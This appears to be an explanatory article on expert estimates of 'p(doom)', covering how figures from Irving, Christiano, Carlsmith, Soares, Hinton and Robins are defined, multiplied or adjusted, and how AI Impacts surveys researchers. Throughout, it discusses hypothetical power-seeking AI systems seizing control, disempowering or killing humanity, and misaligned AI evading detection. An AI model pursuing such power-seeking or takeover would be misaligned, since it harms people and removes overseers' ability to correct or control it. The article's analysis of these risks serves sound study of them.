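# Expert odds on whether AI goes well or badly, and what it means to call the outcome a coin toss

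## What the odds are about

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies have given figures from under 1% to over 99% in interviews, surveys and forecasting panels, and some describe the outcome as a coin toss. People who use the term disagree about which outcomes it covers and what period it applies to, so two people can hold the same beliefs and report different figures, or vice versa.

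In September 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, likened the chance of human extinction to the toss of a coin. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported the remark together with a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers' median estimate was a 10% chance of extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, meaning that humanity survives but permanently loses control over its fate. A 50% chance is five times that median, but the two figures are comparable only if Irving and the researchers were answering the same question.

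### Probabilities for an event that happens once

A credence is how strongly someone believes a claim, expressed as a probability. A person with a credence of 25% finds the claim as likely as drawing a heart from a shuffled pack of cards. Odds give the same information as a ratio, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, 25% is 1 to 3, and 50% is 1 to 1. Going from 10% to 50% therefore multiplies the probability by five and the odds by nine. In ordinary speech, "odds" often means probability. Irving (2026) uses the word this way in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* when he puts our odds of being killed by superintelligent AI at 50%.

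A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another happens. Someone might put the chance that developers build a certain kind of AI at 80%, and the chance that it causes extinction if they do at 10%. If this is the only way AI could cause extinction, the unconditional probability of extinction by AI is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. Forecasters write the conditional probability as P(extinction | AI) and read the bar as "given".

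The median is the middle answer when answers are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 49%, the median is 10% and the mean is 18%, the same figures SMARTmania reports for the AI Impacts survey. If the highest answer rises from 49% to 99%, the mean rises to 28% and the median stays at 10%. A median of 10% means that about half of the researchers put the probability of disaster at 10% or higher, not that one in ten expects a disaster. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports an AI Impacts result this way, saying that 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment.

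Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 separate events a 10% chance, about 20 of them will happen.

This kind of check needs a long series of similar events. An insurer who gives a house one chance in 500 of burning down this year can check whether about 200 of 100,000 such houses burn down. We have no comparable record of civilisations that built machines more capable than themselves. The outcome will be only weak evidence of who had the better number. If one forecaster gives disaster 50%, another gives it 10%, and no disaster happens, the first gave 50% to the actual outcome and the second gave it 90%. The result therefore favours the second by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and an observer who had trusted the two equally should now favour the second by 64% to 36%. Extinction would favour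 the first forecaster by a factor of five, but nobody would be alive to make the comparison.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof, Scripps News reports in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. One can still check a forecaster's record on other questions and whether their figures are consistent. A person who gives 20% to extinction and 15% to "extinction or disempowerment" has made a mistake whatever happens, because the second possibility includes the first and can't be less likely.

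### Outcome, condition and horizon

A probability of disaster has a definite meaning only once its author has decided what counts as a disaster, what has to happen first, and by when it must occur.

The narrowest outcome in common use is extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, told Scripps News that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying". In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI, although many writers use the term (short for existential risk) for any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Because extinction would kill everyone, Gowers can estimate that lowering its probability by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, which is one thousandth of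 a world population of about 8.3 billion. The same calculation doesn't work for disempowerment, which need not kill anyone.

Some people define "doom" more broadly to include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes. A still broader definition could include lasting but lesser losses, such as a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow but in which most people live tolerable lives and some humans remain in charge. Whether such a loss counts as "doom" is partly a question of values, so two people with identical expectations about the future may answer it differently.

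Forecasters who want a verifiable outcome tend to define it by the number of deaths. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters, asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or some 830 million people, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. This definition includes extinction and disasters from which humanity would recover, but excludes disempowerment that kills nobody. A person can, without contradiction, rate such a catastrophe as either more likely or less likely than disempowerment, so nobody can convert a figure for one into a figure for the other without knowing more about that person's beliefs.

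The outcome also includes a cause, and the wording of that cause can easily shift. Irving writes of a 50% chance that we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI, but a little later he writes of being killed by superintelligent AI. A nuclear war between states competing to build such a system would count under the first phrase but not the second. The difference is probably small for Irving's estimate, because his essay is about AI systems that kill people. For someone who worries mainly about wars and engineered diseases, it could make up most of the figure.

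Many estimates are conditional on people building AI of some stated capability. AI Impacts uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on its 2023 survey, gives forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. These forecasts also assume that science continues undisrupted, so a world war that halted research would not count against them.

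Estimates may also cover only AI systems that do not exist yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of whether AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. He later added that the risk from the models available at the time was low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports. The two statements are compatible because the first is about what developers may build over the coming years.

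Forecasts can also be conditional on the pace of AI progress, and this condition can change them a good deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies to stay at about two. Assuming rapid AI progress, experts give a roughly 25% chance that two more of these countries will turn authoritarian by 2040.

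The hardest condition to pin down is what governments and companies do in response. Some forecasters give odds that include the response they expect, while others mean their odds as a warning of what will follow if nothing changes. According to IBTimes UK, Soares puts extinction within the next decade above 50% but says catastrophe is not inevitable, because governments could halt the training of general-purpose AI. His figure would presumably fall if he became sure of a halt. Low figures can be ambiguous in the same way. In a comment under Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader pointed out that some optimists may be counting on a ban or strict regulation. If so, their optimism would be a poor argument against regulating.

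The last part of an estimate is its horizon, the period within which the outcome must occur for the estimate to count as right. In a series of interviews, AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which fixed the outcome and the date and attached no condition. Hubinger's estimate was nearly as complete. He put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" above 10%, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives this horizon correctly in the article, but the summary above it has "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. The error may come from a remark about "the end of the decade" by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic.

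The time horizon makes a large difference to these odds. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about 1% a year, roughly 4% over four years, and 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, over thirty. The risk is unlikely to be so even, because it depends on when the dangerous systems arrive, but a longer horizon can only raise the probability. IBTimes UK paraphrases Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as giving 10 to 20% "over a few decades", while Hubinger gives more than 10% over one decade. The two figures look similar, but Hubinger's is probably more alarming because it covers a shorter period.

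Outcomes described as "permanent" are harder to verify than extinction. An observer in 2100 could establish that people had lost control of their institutions to AI, but could only predict whether the loss would be permanent.

Irving's 50% is for extinction, while the surveyed researchers' median of 10% is for extinction or disempowerment. This difference doesn't explain the gap between the figures. Irving's probability for the wider outcome must be at least 50%, and the researchers' median for extinction alone can be no higher than 10%, so on the same outcome they would be at least as far apart, and perhaps further. Irving also gives no date for extinction. He writes that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the matter, but not when the deaths would come. His figure is one person's estimate, whereas the 10% is the median of 1,489 answers, some of which, Hanania reports,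 were as high as 100%. Irving therefore disagrees with the middle of his profession, but many of its members are closer to him than the median suggests.

### One set of beliefs, four figures

A single person can produce figures almost as far apart as these without changing her mind. Suppose she gives an 80% chance to HLMI by 2100. Given HLMI, she divides her probability among four mutually exclusive outcomes: 10% for extinction, 15% for disempowerment, 25% for some other lasting bad outcome and 50% for a good one. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that whichever outcome follows HLMI happens by 2100, and that AI short of HLMI does no lasting damage.

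| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.80 × 0.10 | 8% |
| Given HLMI, will extinction or disempowerment follow? | 0.10 + 0.15 | 25% |
| Will AI lead to any lasting bad outcome by 2100? | 0.80 × (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25) | 40% |
| Given HLMI, will the outcome be bad? | 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25 | 50%, a coin toss |

A newspaper could report any of the four answers as her p(doom). They range from odds of about 1 to 11.5 (8%) to 1 to 1 (50%). Someone who hears "a coin toss" and thinks of extinction will overestimate the probability she gives it by a factor of about six. The vaguest category, other lasting bad outcomes, makes up half of her 50% chance of a bad outcome, so a listener who would not call those outcomes doom should put her p(doom) at 25%.

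She gives a 40% chance that HLMI will have a bad outcome by 2100, and the same chance that it will have a good one (0.80 × 0.50). The remaining 20% is the chance that nobody builds HLMI by then. She therefore considers good and bad outcomes equally likely, but gives neither a 50% chance. When a third outcome is possible, "as likely to go badly as well" means only that good and bad have equal odds, while "as likely as not to go badly" means that the chance of a bad outcome is 50%.

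Two people can also give the same number while disagreeing about the risk. Suppose a second person gives only 20% to HLMI by 2100 but 40% to extinction if it arrives, which also makes 8% for extinction by 2100. She thinks HLMI is likely by then and fairly unlikely to cause extinction, while he thinks it is unlikely but extremely dangerous. A survey that recorded only the product would show identical answers. Yet if both became certain that HLMI was coming before 2100, her estimate would rise to 10% and his to 40%. Stating both factors helps others understand a forecaster's number.

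### Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and later headed safety at the US government's AI agency. In 2023, he said on the podcast *Bankless* that there was roughly a 10 to 20% chance that AI takes over and a large part of humanity, perhaps the majority, dies. The resulting headline, Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, kept only the upper end of the range and replaced the outcome he described with the vaguer word "apocalypse". Christiano published a list of separate estimates the same year, largely because, he explained, people had misinterpreted figures he gave on a podcast.

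He first distinguished people dying from the future going badly. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and that people failed to build systems that share human values or care much about helping humans. He thought a takeover might kill no one and might not even be terrible, though he expected it to be bad on the whole. He also distinguished deaths caused by AI from deaths that happen soon after people build "powerful AI", which he defined as AI that can make human labour obsolete. Such AI might speed up technological change so much that something else kills people.

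| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% later, by smarter systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

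The rows overlap, so adding 22%, 20% and 46% would count some futures two or three times. Takeovers that kill most people within the ten years account for 11 points in every row. That is half of the takeover probability, and the other half covers takeovers that most people survive and any that kill most people later. The 46% is the probability of what Christiano called an irreversibly damaged future. Most humans die within ten years in 20 of those 46 points, or about 43%, and in the rest most people survive at least that long.

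None of the three figures is a probability of extinction. When asked, Christiano said that "most humans" meant more than half, so his probability that everyone dies within the ten years can be at most 20%. He did not say how much lower it was. He also conceded that he had been imprecise in building up the 46%, because he had treated most humans dying and extinction as nearly the same thing. His ten years start when powerful AI arrives, so converting the 20% or the 46% into a figure for 2050 or 2100 also requires knowing when he expected that arrival.

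Someone looking for Christiano's p(doom) in 2023 could therefore report 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%, and the last is close to a coin toss. He called these figures best guesses with half a significant figure of precision, and said he might answer 50% one day and 66% or 33% the next. He also said that only the 15% had much to do with his job.

His odds depended at least as much on the efforts people made to prevent a takeover as on which outcome he was estimating. His main figures assumed realistic efforts. When a reader asked about a world without them, he put the chance of takeover by systems that humans build at about 50%, compared with 15% in his main list. He put the chance that it would eventually happen at perhaps 80 to 90% if nobody ever made an effort. He added that "no effort" was hard to define, since a company that fixes a dangerous product in order to sell it is already making an effort.

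In September 2026 Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes the warning without any figure. He gave a figure in November, in three lectures. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he believes the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes they will do better than that, but thinks the risk is exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

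This coin flip is most comparable to his 2023 estimate of 50% for a world that makes no effort, and by that comparison his estimate has barely changed. It is more than double his 22% from 2023, but that figure allowed for precautions, which the coin flip leaves out. His warnings have plainly become more urgent, and his probability of a takeover with realistic precautions may well have risen too. The size of any rise can't be worked out from the 22% and the coin flip, because they are estimates under different assumptions.

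## How one expert arrives at a number

There is no standard way to calculate p(doom). According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each figure reflects one person's judgement of factors such as when advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make safe and how well governments will handle it. An expert can judge the whole question at once, break the path to disaster into steps, look for similar cases in the past, or rely on other people's opinions. Many estimates mix these methods.

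### Direct judgement

The simplest method is to think about the question and name a number. In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, how likely she was to die from AI before 2100. She said that, off the top of her head, it was something like 20%. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Both answers appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of such remarks.

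A direct judgement can draw on everything the expert knows, including impressions she would struggle to put into words. She also doesn't have to decide in advance which chain of events matters. Direct judgement works well in fields such as weather forecasting, because experts soon learn which of their predictions were wrong. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that forecasters of advanced AI still lack such feedback. They also note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk.

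When two experts give odds of 20% and 60%, the numbers alone don't show why they disagree. One may expect AI to develop faster, or the other may have more faith in regulators. To find out, they have to break their estimates down into the assumptions behind them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke down the probability that AI systems would seize power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what they could gain from power over people. He called them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

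His argument has six premises. He gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, so he could multiply the probabilities. The last column below shows the product after each premise.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
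| Some of them do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He would have added a point or two for takeovers that don't fit all the premises, for example because somebody builds a dangerous system out of curiosity despite little incentive to. He left out disasters in which people misuse AI, so his figure covers only part of what others mean by p(doom).

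Carlsmith gives reasons for his figures, and a reader can dispute them one at a time. He found it hard to judge whether safe systems would be much more difficult to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. Developers select systems for how they behave and don't directly control or understand their objectives, which favours a high figure. But fifty years is a long time to make progress, and he expected tests to expose many faults before anyone put a system to use. He gave only a 40% chance that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would escalate to disempowerment, because the two are so far apart.

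Small changes to the factors have a large effect on the product. If the first five probabilities are each ten points lower and the last stays at 95%, the product falls to 1.8%. If they are each ten points higher, it rises to 12%, more than six times as much. Yet few people could say with confidence whether a premise like these deserves 40% or 50%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. His own best estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

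In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so a reader can't tell which premises he now thought more likely. Modest changes would have been enough. For example, raising each 65% in the table to 75%, each 80% to 92% and each 40% to 46% would bring the product to 10.4%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares heads, argues that people who multiply the probabilities of a long series of steps tend to get answers that are far too low, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast for Donald Trump's first campaign for the Republican nomination, which Trump won. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through, gave him a 50% chance at each and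 arrived at about 2%.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of how multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can mislead. A forecaster has to ask how likely each stage is if all the earlier ones have happened, and Silver probably didn't. Even people who know this rule tend to apply it too weakly, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen. They may also overlook other routes to the same outcome. People also like to give middling probabilities, so someone who lists enough stages can make anything look improbable.

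The first error can be large. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, and in the other each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, we are probably in the first kind of world, and the chance of the second step rises to 82%. If the first five steps happen, the chance of the sixth is about 90%. The correct probability that all six happen is 27%, about seventeen times the naive answer.

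Soares objected to Carlsmith's 5% in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain by giving each step about 50% will arrive at 12.5% after three steps and about 1.5% after six, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's answer lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it reflected the number of steps more than anything about AI.

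Carlsmith anticipated the problem and included a shorter version of the argument, with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones, and 20% to the dangerous ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. The match is weaker support than it looks, because he chose these figures after getting used to the longer argument and tried to keep the two consistent.

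Soares's own figures for the short version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then tried the six-premise version with quick guesses and got about 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he was prone to the fallacy too. But the drop is small compared with the gap between him and Carlsmith. His estimates are higher than Carlsmith's by a factor of 1.3 on whether the systems will be feasible by 2070, 2.7 on how hard it is to make them safe, and almost 5 on whether catastrophe follows. The last two account for most of the disagreement. Soares also had a somewhat different class of dangerous AI in mind, which may explain some of it.

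Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. To estimate the chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats him, one should multiply the probabilities of the three events. He thought a good argument should have only as many steps as its subject requires, and that any common cause behind several steps should be a separate premise. If Trump's skill as a campaigner would carry him through all six stages, the forecaster should have asked how likely he was to have that skill. Carlsmith also pointed out that a shorter argument, or a direct guess, can hide how many things have to happen.

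Kaufman defended the method on similar grounds after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, would work. Kaufman answered that he had used conditional probabilities, and that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of customers who get through each stage of a purchase. He conceded that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. The comparison with sales is limited because a business can count how many customers drop out at each stage and correct its figures.

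The fallacy can explain only part of the gap between 5% and 77%. Carlsmith's probabilities for his first three premises multiply to 20.8%, so his total could rise no higher than that even if the other three were certain. To reach Soares's 77%, he would also have to change his mind about when APS systems will arrive, how strong the incentives to build them will be, or how hard they are to make safe.

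### Arguments that push the estimate up

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had made disaster depend on a series of conditions, so that the failure of any one counted as survival. In his reversed version, humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful about safety. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of disaster. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He wanted to show that someone who seems just as cautious could reach the opposite conclusion by making survival, rather than disaster, depend on every condition being met. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* contains a related complaint, that Carlsmith's steps focus on avoiding a catastrophe when people should be asking how to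 reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

Carlsmith answered that humanity doesn't strictly need all three conditions. It might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve the problem if it turns out to be easy. The 22.5% leaves out those chances, just as Carlsmith's 5% leaves out takeovers that don't fit his premises.

A list of separate ways to fail can also inflate an estimate. Suppose AI could cause a disaster in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a true probability of 1%, for a total of 10%. Someone who considers them one by one may think 4% is a modest estimate for each and end up at 40%. TFD, in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, calls this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. TFD adds that people rarely do the sum and are more likely to say that there are many routes to disaster and let the listener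 imagine a large total. The argument is sound if the individual probabilities are right and no future is counted twice.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a rule that prevents such overlaps. Let C be a specified catastrophe and E the permanent loss of humanity's future. Then P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C). The second term covers futures in which people gradually lose control of their institutions without any single catastrophe. The terms can't overlap, so adding them counts no future twice. The paper gives no figure, on the grounds that one would need an explicit probabilistic model and evidence to support it.

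*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) offers a model based on four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable systems that have such goals. The model multiplies the probabilities that each of these fails, given that the previous ones have failed, to get the probability of disaster. If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is about 6%. If they are all 90%, it is about 66%.

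Just as Carlsmith's multiplication may have made his estimate too low by leaving out routes to disaster, this one could be too high because it leaves out routes to survival. For example, several superhuman systems might keep one another in check. If that had a 30% chance of saving humanity when everything else had failed, the estimate would fall from 66% to 46%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, uses the model to illustrate the philosophical limits of such "linear" treatments of risk. Cappelen and colleagues say in a reply to critics that they are considering failures over thousands of years, an unusually long horizon, so their figures can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070.

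Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, publishes enough of his working to show how much the arrangement of the steps matters. He starts from eleven claims that Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate programme about AI risk, collected from people who reject the case for doom. Robins merges two of them and leaves one without a figure. These are his probabilities that the other claims are true:

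| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| AGI (AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks) isn't coming soon | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 15% |
| People will identify a misaligned AGI and stop it | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% |
| Keeping superhuman AI aligned with human aims is a tractable problem | 20% |
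| Once people solve that problem, they will enjoy peace | 80% |
| Misaligned superhuman AI will spare us | 1% |

The probability that all nine claims are false is 6.6%. Robins puts the probability of disaster at 42.22% because he doesn't think they all have to be false for disaster to happen. His figure fits a calculation that uses the same nine judgements but has two branches, both of which require AGI to arrive (95%). In the first, AGI is dangerous because it is neither moral, nor unambitious, nor successfully aligned (0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 51%), and nothing then saves humanity (0.70 × 0.99³, or 68%). This branch contributes 32.9 percentage points. In the second, AGI is safe (49%) but people don't enjoy peace (20%), which contributes 9.3 points.

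### Comparison with past cases

Another way to estimate a probability is to find similar cases, which forecasters call a reference class, and count how often they ended badly. This method doesn't require a detailed story about the future, so the estimate doesn't depend on which steps the forecaster chose. Carlsmith used it to check his own argument. He felt that very specific visions of the future are generally wrong, often for reasons their authors never considered.

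The difficulty is that AI belongs to many classes. Laplace's rule of succession is one way to turn a class into a number. If an event happened in k of n past cases, the rule gives it a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) in the next one. It assumes that every underlying frequency was equally plausible before the first case. The first two records below are illustrative round numbers, and the third is a count from Robins.

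| Comparison class | Extinctions so far | Probability for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecies that the world was about to end | 0 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Major new technologies | 0 in 100 | 1% |
| Innovations whose own leading experts warned of human extinction | 0 in 1 | 33% |

The answers differ by a factor of more than 300, although none of the classes includes a case of human extinction. The smallest class gives the highest figure, 33%. It has only one past case, nuclear weapons, so the figure comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption.

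Between 2025 and 2026, Robins changed the reference class he compares AI warnings with. He had lowered his estimate because so many predictions of doom had failed. He now thinks that was the wrong comparison, since most of the earlier prophets were cranks, swindlers or zealots with little connection to the science they invoked, while the people who warn about AI include some of its leading researchers. This is a fair reason to give the warnings more weight than a prophecy, but we can't tell how much more from a class with only one member. He also argues that a record without extinctions proves nothing, because nobody would be alive to observe any other record. That may be true of extinction, but it doesn't apply to disasters that kill, say, a tenth of humanity, because the survivors could observe them.

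Many economists naturally compare AI to ordinary technologies. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) class present-day AI with the steam engine, electricity and computers, which spread through the whole economy and made human work more productive. They expect the comparison to fail once machines can do every economically valuable task better than people, because machines would then replace workers instead of assisting them. After that, they expect some form of irreversible AI takeover. Whether AI will remain comparable to past technologies therefore depends on what it will be able to do, which those technologies can't tell us.

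People who are more worried often compare AI to a new species. They argue that humans now largely control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be wary of building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, while people will shape the AI systems they build. The comparison also supports disempowerment better than extinction, since chimpanzees still exist.

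Experts also use past cases to judge individual steps of an argument. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about whether a serious but survivable AI accident would make governments act. Carlsmith pointed to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, after which countries such as the United States built much less nuclear power. Soares pointed instead to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He argued that governments had failed to ban it even after the Covid-19 pandemic, although its benefits were doubtful and only a few academics defended it. Carlsmith called this example fairly compelling but still expected a vivid enough AI disaster to cause a strong reaction.

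### Deference to others

An expert who notices that equally informed people disagree with her has some reason to move towards their view, because they may know things she doesn't and their mistakes may partly cancel hers. Hinton has explained that he makes this adjustment, lowering his own estimate to allow for colleagues who think the risk is smaller. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* includes his 2024 remark that he thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but in public he usually says 10 to 20%.

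The adjustment is large. If Hinton's own figure is 50% and his colleagues average 5%, he would have to weight his own view at only about 22% to arrive at 15%. Hinton therefore has two p(doom)s, and people quote both. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%, while IBTimes UK gives 10 to 20%. Neither is wrong, but a reader who compares his 10 to 20% with another person's unadjusted figure will underestimate how worried Hinton is.

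Robins gives numbers for the same adjustment. Superforecasters are generalists who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, and their median probability that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. Robins gave this a weight of 60% and his own 42.22% a weight of 40%, which gives 17.42%. He admits the 60% is largely arbitrary. With the 80% weight he gave superforecasters a year earlier, the result would have been about 9%. He also says he could have adjusted on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same 60/40 weights would have given about 5%.

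The number also depends on whom one defers to. Robins respects the superforecasters' record but notes that they earned it on short-term questions with clear answers. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it did. In 2025 he also deferred to AI developers and government officials because they seemed unconcerned. A year later, many developers were issuing warnings, and he had decided that the earlier silence was poor evidence of safety. His final figure rose about fivefold, from 3.38% to 17.42%, while the estimate from his own reasoning rose only from 37.5% to 42.22%. Most of the increase came from changes in how much weight he gave to other people's views and to the failure of past prophecies.

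Most of the people Carlsmith discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues who were already concerned about it, and he expected this to distort his judgement in ways that were hard to correct. If he had deferred to them, he would have been relying on a group that formed because its members shared a view.

When experts adjust their odds towards each other's, some opinions count more than once. Suppose Ann privately puts the chance of disaster at 50% and Ben puts it at 10%. Their evidence is equally good, so a fair average is 30%. Ann knows Ben's view, averages it with her own and announces 30%. Ben takes this for Ann's private opinion, averages it with his 10% and announces 20%. A journalist who averages the two announcements gets 25%. Ben's opinion has five-eighths of the weight in that average instead of half, because it was already part of the number Ann announced. If Ben had spoken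 first, the journalist would have got 35%.

The announcements also make the two look closer than they are. Their private figures are 40 points apart, but their public ones are only 10 points apart. If they keep adjusting, the gap will shrink further, and outsiders may think a consensus is forming even though neither has learned anything new about AI.

Experts can prevent much of this by giving two figures, one from their own reasoning and one that allows for other people's views, as Hinton and Robins do. Someone combining many opinions should use the first, since the second already reflects some of the others. Carlsmith's 5% is harder to use this way. He tried to make his probabilities account for his doubts about specific visions of the future and about the people he associates with, so a reader who lowers his figure for the same reasons would count them twice.

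Language models may add another hidden repetition. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports models' answers to a question taken word for word from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Their 10% may come from weighing the arguments or from repeating estimates in the human writing they were trained on. If they are repeating estimates, an expert who moves towards their answer is deferring to people whose views she may already have counted.

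## Surveys of AI researchers

The question put to those language models comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Carlsmith and Robins each chose to work out and publish a figure, whereas most of the researchers surveyed have never given a p(doom) in public. Asking a large group of them the same question can show which answers are typical and how widely they vary, but only if the researchers who respond resemble those who don't. AI Impacts and its critics disagree about whether they do.

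### How AI Impacts runs the survey

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, explained the method in the organization's *FAQ* in October 2025, mostly using figures from the 2023 round. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could find contact details for who had published at six leading venues for AI research. The venues were five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR). Earlier rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML. An "AI researcher" in these results is therefore someone who has published at one of these venues, and may not have studied the dangers of AI.

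In 2023, 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. Grace's team announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid participants $50. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people's views on risk would have less influence on whether they took part. Before the launch, test participants explained aloud how they understood each question as they worked through the survey.

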